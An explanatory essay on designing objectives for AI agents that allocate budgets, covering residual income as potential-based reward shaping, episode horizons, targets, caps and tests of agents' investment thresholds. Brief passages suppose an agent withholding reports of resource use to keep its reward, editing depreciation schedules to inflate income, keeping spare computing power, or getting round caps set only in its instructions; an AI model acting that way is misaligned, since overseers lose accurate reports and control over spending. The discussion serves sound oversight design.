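In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model moves capital between a company's business units after considering conflicting advice from four executives, whom it also simulates. In each of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, fixed rules score the model's plan on whether it is feasible, takes account of the advice and past decisions, and moves a suitable amount of capital.

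Dai and colleagues tested five language models, most of them small, once on each scenario. The most common failure was moving too little capital, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. Only 5 plans broke the benchmark's hard constraints. Average scores ranged from 63.9 to 73.9 out of 100, but there were no human results for comparison.

This caution resembles underinvestment under ROI, but the models had no ROI target. The researchers also did not calculate the NPV lost through overly cautious plans. They compared the amount moved with a range they considered acceptable, so the result depends partly on their judgement. Two scenarios suggest that caution is not a fixed trait of a model. In the first, a unit in a growing market needed money while the company was short of cash. In the second, a unit that had received extra funding lost 35% of its potential market.

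| Model | Capital moved, first scenario | Score | Capital moved, second scenario | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |

Qwen-Plus and Nemotron-9B were among the models that invested least in the first scenario and most in the second, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse. Each was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

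To separate a model's skill from the effect of its objective, researchers would have to give it the same projects under different measures, as Arnold, Gillenkirch and Welker did with people. None of the experiments above did this with ROI and RI. A simple test could use the earlier division, which earns 20% and can buy equipment returning 15%. A capable model that follows its instructions should refuse the equipment when told to maximise ROI and accept it when told to maximise RI. If it refused both times, the cause would be excessive caution or poor arithmetic rather than the measure. If it accepted both times, it might have miscalculated ROI, or ignored the target and done what the owner would want.

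## Choosing an objective for an AI agent that allocates resources

Anyone who gives an AI agent a budget has to write down an objective, and the measures that companies use for managers are obvious candidates. The theory of those measures assumes an agent with a salary, a career and a dislike of risk. An AI agent has none of these, but its written objective, discount factor (the value today of one unit of reward at the next step) and training horizon (the number of steps over which training adds up the rewards) can distort its choices in similar ways.

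### What carries over from managers

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent will learn things the user never sees, and the user hasn't said which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask for consent. Kolt finds agency theory useful for describing such problems, but he doubts that its usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

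Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. Designers, like people who draft contracts, can't foresee every circumstance, and some of what they value is too hard to specify or verify. Like Wang and Huang, they apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to software. An agent can neglect unmeasured tasks even without a salary, because it has limited computing power to divide between tasks, as the plant manager had limited hours.

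Other results do depend on pay. In the earlier example from Dutta and Reichelstein's model, the best yearly charge was 408.4 because the manager received 20% of residual income (RI). If the manager received no share, it would be 402.1, the charge at the cost of capital. A reward in training is only a number and costs the owner nothing, so this reason for a higher charge doesn't apply. The owner also doesn't have to compensate software for bearing risk, although a noisy reward may slow down its training.

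The essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* points out that computing power could take the place of a wage. If an agent could keep unused computing power for its own purposes, the owner would again lose resources to the agent because of its private information, and a higher charge could again make sense.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that much else carries over. The conclusions of agency models often change when their assumptions change slightly. The models also rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. The essay reports that a long search and conversations with specialists turned up only two papers that do. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The proofs about RI, for example, assume that a manager can only accept or reject projects and choose their size. An AI agent with access to the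 accounts could raise its RI by editing the depreciation schedule, and no choice of capital charge would prevent that.

### Residual income as a shaped reward

A learning agent that spends money now and sees the benefit much later may struggle to connect the two. Designers can help by adding intermediate rewards (reward shaping), but these can also change what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball. It may learn to repeatedly touch the ball and let it go instead of trying to win.

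Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the policies that were best without the extra reward are still the best ones. Suppose the football agent's potential is 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Touching the ball earns 0.9. Letting go costs 1 at the next step, which is worth −0.9 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle.

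RI has the same form. As shown earlier, RI in year t is Cₜ + Bₜ − (1 + r)Bₜ₋₁, where C is cash, B is closing book value and r is the cost of capital. Let γ = 1/(1 + r) and let the potential be (1 + r) times book value. Then

γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ = Bₜ − (1 + r)Bₜ₋₁,

so RI is cash flow plus a shaping reward. The factor of 1 + r appears because accountants calculate the capital charge at the end of the year, when a year's interest is due on the opening book value.

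For example, an AI agent can spend 100 on a search index that will save 60 in each of the next two years. The cost of capital is 10%, and the accounts use straight-line depreciation.

| | Purchase | Year 1 | Year 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −100 | 60 | 60 | 4.1 |
| Closing book value | 100 | 50 | 0 | |
| Shaping reward | 100 | −60 | −55 | 0 |
| RI | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.1 |

The shaping reward refunds the agent's outlay at purchase, then takes the refund back with interest over the next two years, so its discounted total is zero. This is the present-value identity in another form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the general case. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state by that state's potential, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. If the agent starts with no assets,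 that potential is zero and the values don't change either.

According to *Reinforcement Learning*, shaping a simple learning agent's rewards is also equivalent to using the potential as the agent's first estimate of each state's value. Book value is then a first guess at what an asset will still bring in. Just after purchase, the index has a book value of 100, and its future savings are worth 104.1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects how quickly an agent learns, but not which policy is best.

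As *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse, if a shaping reward can't be written in this form, there is some environment in which none of the best policies under the new reward is best under the original one. Reichelstein's *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation* reached its similar uniqueness result for RI two years before the theorem was published. Unlike an owner who doesn't know the manager's discount rate, a designer who sets the agent's discount factor can use any complete depreciation schedule, as long as the agent's horizon covers the whole project.

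The shaping formula has to use the agent's own discount factor. Ordinary profit breaks this condition because it equals cash plus Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁, which is the shaping formula with a discount factor of 1. So an agent rewarded for profit would tend to overinvest, like a manager paid on earnings.

Designers sometimes break the condition on purpose. In *Reinforcement learning for ion shuttling on trapped-ion quantum computers* (2026), the discount factor in the shaping formula is higher than the agent's own, which makes the agent favour immediate increases in potential. The equivalent in a company is a capital charge below the discount rate, which rewards the agent for holding assets. With a charge of 5%, an index that saved only 55 a year would have an RI of 0 in the first year and 2.5 in the second. The agent would therefore buy it, even though its net present value (NPV) is −4.5.

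The potential can depend on time as well as on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits this extension to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). The extension covers a book value that falls on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to the asset.

### When the agent's horizon ends before the project

Developers usually train agents in episodes of limited length. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping is harmless in such episodes only if the final potential doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to ensure this is to set the final potential to zero, which for RI means writing off any remaining book value when the episode ends.

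This keeps the best policy for the episode unchanged, but that policy may be wrong for the owner. For example, the episode might end one year after the agent can buy the index that saves 60 a year.

| What the agent's reward includes | Discounted total from buying |
|---|---|
| Cash only | −45.5 |
| RI, with the remaining book value written off | −45.5 |
| RI, with a straight-line book value of 50 left | 0 |
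| RI, with an annuity book value of 52.4 left | 2.2 |
| Cash, plus the true value of the second year's saving | 4.1 |

The first two agents reject the index because neither receives credit for the second year. Leaving the book value in place violates the theorem's condition but improves the decision here. With the annuity schedule, the agent accepts the index, for the same reason the schedule worked for a manager about to leave.

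The remaining book value can also give an unprofitable project a positive RI. If an index saves 65 in the first year and nothing afterwards, its first-year RI under straight-line depreciation is 65 − 50 − 10 = 5. The agent buys it, although its NPV is −40.9. Crediting unfinished projects at book value prevents underinvestment only if the depreciation schedule roughly matches the timing of their benefits. Otherwise it can cause overinvestment.

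Alternatively, the designer can lengthen the episode until most projects have finished. The agent's feedback then reflects actual results instead of an accountant's estimate, but it arrives later and is harder to trace to particular decisions. When a language model receives its objective as a written instruction, the user may not know what time horizon the model will apply. The instruction should state one, and the user should test whether the model follows it.

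### A difference or a ratio, and the price of resources

For most allocation decisions, the better objective is the value the agent obtains minus the cost of the resources it uses. This prevents the agent from refusing projects that return more than the resources cost but less than its current average. A ratio of the two suits the special case described earlier, in which the budget is fixed and there are more good projects than it can cover.

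Maximizing residual income makes an agent more sensitive to errors in its estimates than ranking projects by return. Suppose the agent overestimates the benefits of every project by half. With a capital charge of 10%, it will accept a project that costs 100 and earns only 7 a year, because it expects 10.5. An agent that ranked projects by return would still rank them correctly, since every return is too high by the same factor. An optimistic agent can therefore overinvest when its objective is residual income, so the user should compare its forecasts with results before giving it a large budget.

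Subtracting costs from value also requires a price for every resource the agent can use, including other people's time. Suppose an agent can ask an employee to review its plan for a task worth 200. The review takes half an hour and raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, a gain of 20. If an hour of the employee's time is worth 60, the review costs 30, so the agent should skip it. An objective that counts only money and computing power would make the agent request a review every time, losing the company 10 on each task. But if the employee would otherwise be idle, the true cost is close to zero, and charging 30 makes the agent forgo a gain of 20.

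A company should charge an agent for computing power at the value of its best alternative use, which may differ from what the company pays for it. If an hour on the company's own machine costs 1 in electricity but the machine could be running another job worth 8, the company should charge the agent 8. At night, when no other job is waiting, it should charge only 1. A single price all day would encourage too much use at busy times, too little at quiet ones, or both.

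The user will have to revise the objective as these values change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a contract that both parties expect to renegotiate. They add that a sufficiently strategic agent might withhold information to keep its original reward. For example, an agent that scores well because its objective treats human time as free would have a reason not to report how many hours it uses. The user can avoid relying on such reports by recording the use of each resource separately.

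### Fixed targets and hard caps

A user might give an agent a target to reach, instead of a quantity to maximise, to keep it from pushing a measure too far. The target also changes the agent's attitude to risk, as the earlier example of managers' budget targets showed. Suppose the agent in Kolt's example has $800,000 just before the deadline, and can either keep it or make a bet with a 10% chance of reaching $1 million and a 90% chance of losing everything. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the $1 million target makes the bet, although the expected result is only $100,000.

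In *Utility - Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson analyse this problem for executives who set targets for managers. High targets encourage managers to seek risk, and low ones encourage caution. In the example below, each project's result is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the principal wants the highest average result.

| Project | Range of results | Average | Chance of reaching 80 | Chance of reaching 160 |
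|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 to 110 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Growth | 60 to 180 | 120 | 83% | 17% |
| Gamble | 0 to 220 | 110 | 64% | 27% |

The agent chooses the steady project when its target is 80 and the gamble when its target is 160. The principal would want growth in both cases.

Abbas and Matheson solve this by giving each project its own target, which they call its aspiration equivalent. The principal first rates every possible result on a scale from 0 to 1, then sets each project's target so that the chance of exceeding it equals the project's average rating. If the ratings in the example rise linearly, with a result of 0 rated 0 and a result of 220 rated 1, the targets are 100.9 for the steady project, 114.5 for growth and 110 for the gamble. The chances of exceeding them are 45%, 55% and 50%, so the agent chooses growth.

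This removes the conflict, but the principal needs the probabilities of every project's results to set the targets. Abbas and Matheson assume that the principal and agent agree on these probabilities, or that the principal trusts the agent's figures. If the agent supplied the figures and could gain from an easier target, it would have reason to understate a project's prospects.

The user could also ask for an exact average amount. Suppose an agent that stocks spare parts should order an average of five a week. This target removes the incentive to buy as many as possible, but the agent could meet it by ordering 30 parts one week in six, chosen at random, and none in the others. If it can also order three or six, it could order six with probability two thirds and three otherwise, which gives the same average without the extremes. The objective therefore has to limit the variation as well as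 fix the average. An exact average also gives the agent no reason to take advantage of an unusually good opportunity, such as a week in which parts are half price.

When the user can't measure value well, a hard cap on spending limits the loss. Suppose each unit the agent spends on a task has a measured value of 1.2 but a true value of 0.8. An agent that maximises measured value minus cost will spend without limit and lose 0.2 on each unit. A cap of 100 limits the loss to 20. But as in the earlier results on spending caps, the same cap would make the agent miss profit on an exceptionally good project.

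A cap also works only if the agent can't get around it. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* points out that economists who study delegation without pay look for the best restrictions on an agent's actions but assume the principal can enforce them. A limit that a bank or cloud provider enforces is therefore safer than one that appears only in the agent's instructions.

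### Training on the user's own trade-offs

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training software on exactly the user's objective, with each cost weighted by how much it matters to the user, can give worse results, even when they judged the software by that same objective.

The experiments covered two kinds of image classification. Neural networks screened chest X-rays for diseases, and another type of model sorted pictures of objects and animals from the standard CIFAR collections. In the main tests, the user cared 99 times as much about one category as about any other, as a doctor might care far more about missing a case of pneumonia than about a false alarm.

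One set of models trained with these weights, so an error on the important category brought a penalty 99 times as large. The other set trained without weights, and the researchers then adjusted its predictions with a formula. If a neutral model gives a patient a probability q of having pneumonia and there are only two categories, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A probability of 2% becomes 67%, so the system reports pneumonia. The table shows results averaged over five training runs. Lower weighted loss and higher decision scores are better.

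| Important category | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, trained with weights | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
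| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training with later adjustment gave a lower average weighted loss in every case, by 1.4% to 27%. The final decisions improved less, and for two of the diseases the two methods did equally well. Autor and colleagues used each run's best result on the test images at any point in training, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would in use.

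Their explanation is that the model has two tasks, learning what the images show and choosing an answer. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for an image with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. Since both predictions are high, the model gains less from telling the two images apart.

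For example, suppose half of all images show pneumonia, and at first the model can't tell which ones. It then learns to divide the images into two equal groups, with a 10% chance of pneumonia in one and 90% in the other. With the logarithmic penalty that Autor and colleagues used, this reduces the neutral loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%. Increasing the weights on every category wouldn't help, because developers would normally offset the increase by making each training step smaller.

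Weighted training might do better where early learning is easy, because the weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, as Autor and colleagues note. The user's trade-offs still have to be included at some stage, since neutral training with no adjustment did worse than weighted training.

This suggests separating the forecast from the charge for resources when designing an agent that allocates them. The developer would train a model to predict as accurately as possible how likely a task is to succeed at each level of spending. The agent would then subtract the cost of each level at the current price and choose the best one. If the price of computing power halved, the user could change one number without retraining the model. The evidence for this design is indirect, because Autor and colleagues tested single classifications, not sequences of spending decisions. The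 evidence also doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning that trains a model to act without a separate forecast.

### Finding the return at which an agent refuses

A user can extend the earlier test, which offered an agent a single project returning 15%, by offering projects with a range of returns and noting the lowest return the agent accepts. The agent again manages a division that earns 20% on its assets, and the cost of capital is 10%. The projects have equal size and risk, constant profits, and returns of 4%, 6%, 8% and so on up to 32%. The user then repeats the test with a different average return or cost of capital. The table gives the return above which each of four kinds of agent would accept a project.

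| Division's average return | Cost of capital | Maximises RI | Maximises ROI | Uses a fixed 15% hurdle | Wants 4 points above the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 14% |

An agent that refuses everything below 14% in the first row might be cautious or using a fixed hurdle of 14%. The third row distinguishes the two, because the cautious agent's threshold rises to 18% while a fixed hurdle stays at 14%. A threshold that follows the division's average return is evidence that the agent is protecting a ratio, even if its instructions don't include one.

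Each offer should start from the same accounts in a new session, since accepting a project changes the average return. The user should state profits and assets as amounts of money and ask separately for the resulting ROI and RI, to distinguish arithmetic mistakes from a different objective. A language model's answers also vary from run to run. If an agent accepts a project about half the time, 20 repetitions measure that share with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 100 repetitions reduce it to 5. Running the same offers with an irrelevant sentence in place of the objective would show whether the wording alone changes the answers, as it may have in Nabi and colleagues' experiment with coding agents.

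The user can find the agent's horizon with the same method, by offering projects with the same positive NPV whose benefits arrive after one, two or five years and recording the delay at which the agent begins to refuse them. To test decisions about computing power, the user can offer further attempts at a task, each with a stated price and chance of success. An attempt that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of solving a task worth 1 is worth 0.05, so the agent should buy it at a price of 0.04 and refuse it at 0.06.

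A model may recognise such questions from accounting textbooks and answer them correctly, yet behave differently when it controls a real budget. The user should also require the agent, once it is deployed, to record every project it considers, with its forecast and the reason for its decision. Software can keep this record at little cost. Where the sums are small, the user can then fund a random sample of the rejected projects and compare their returns with the cost of capital.
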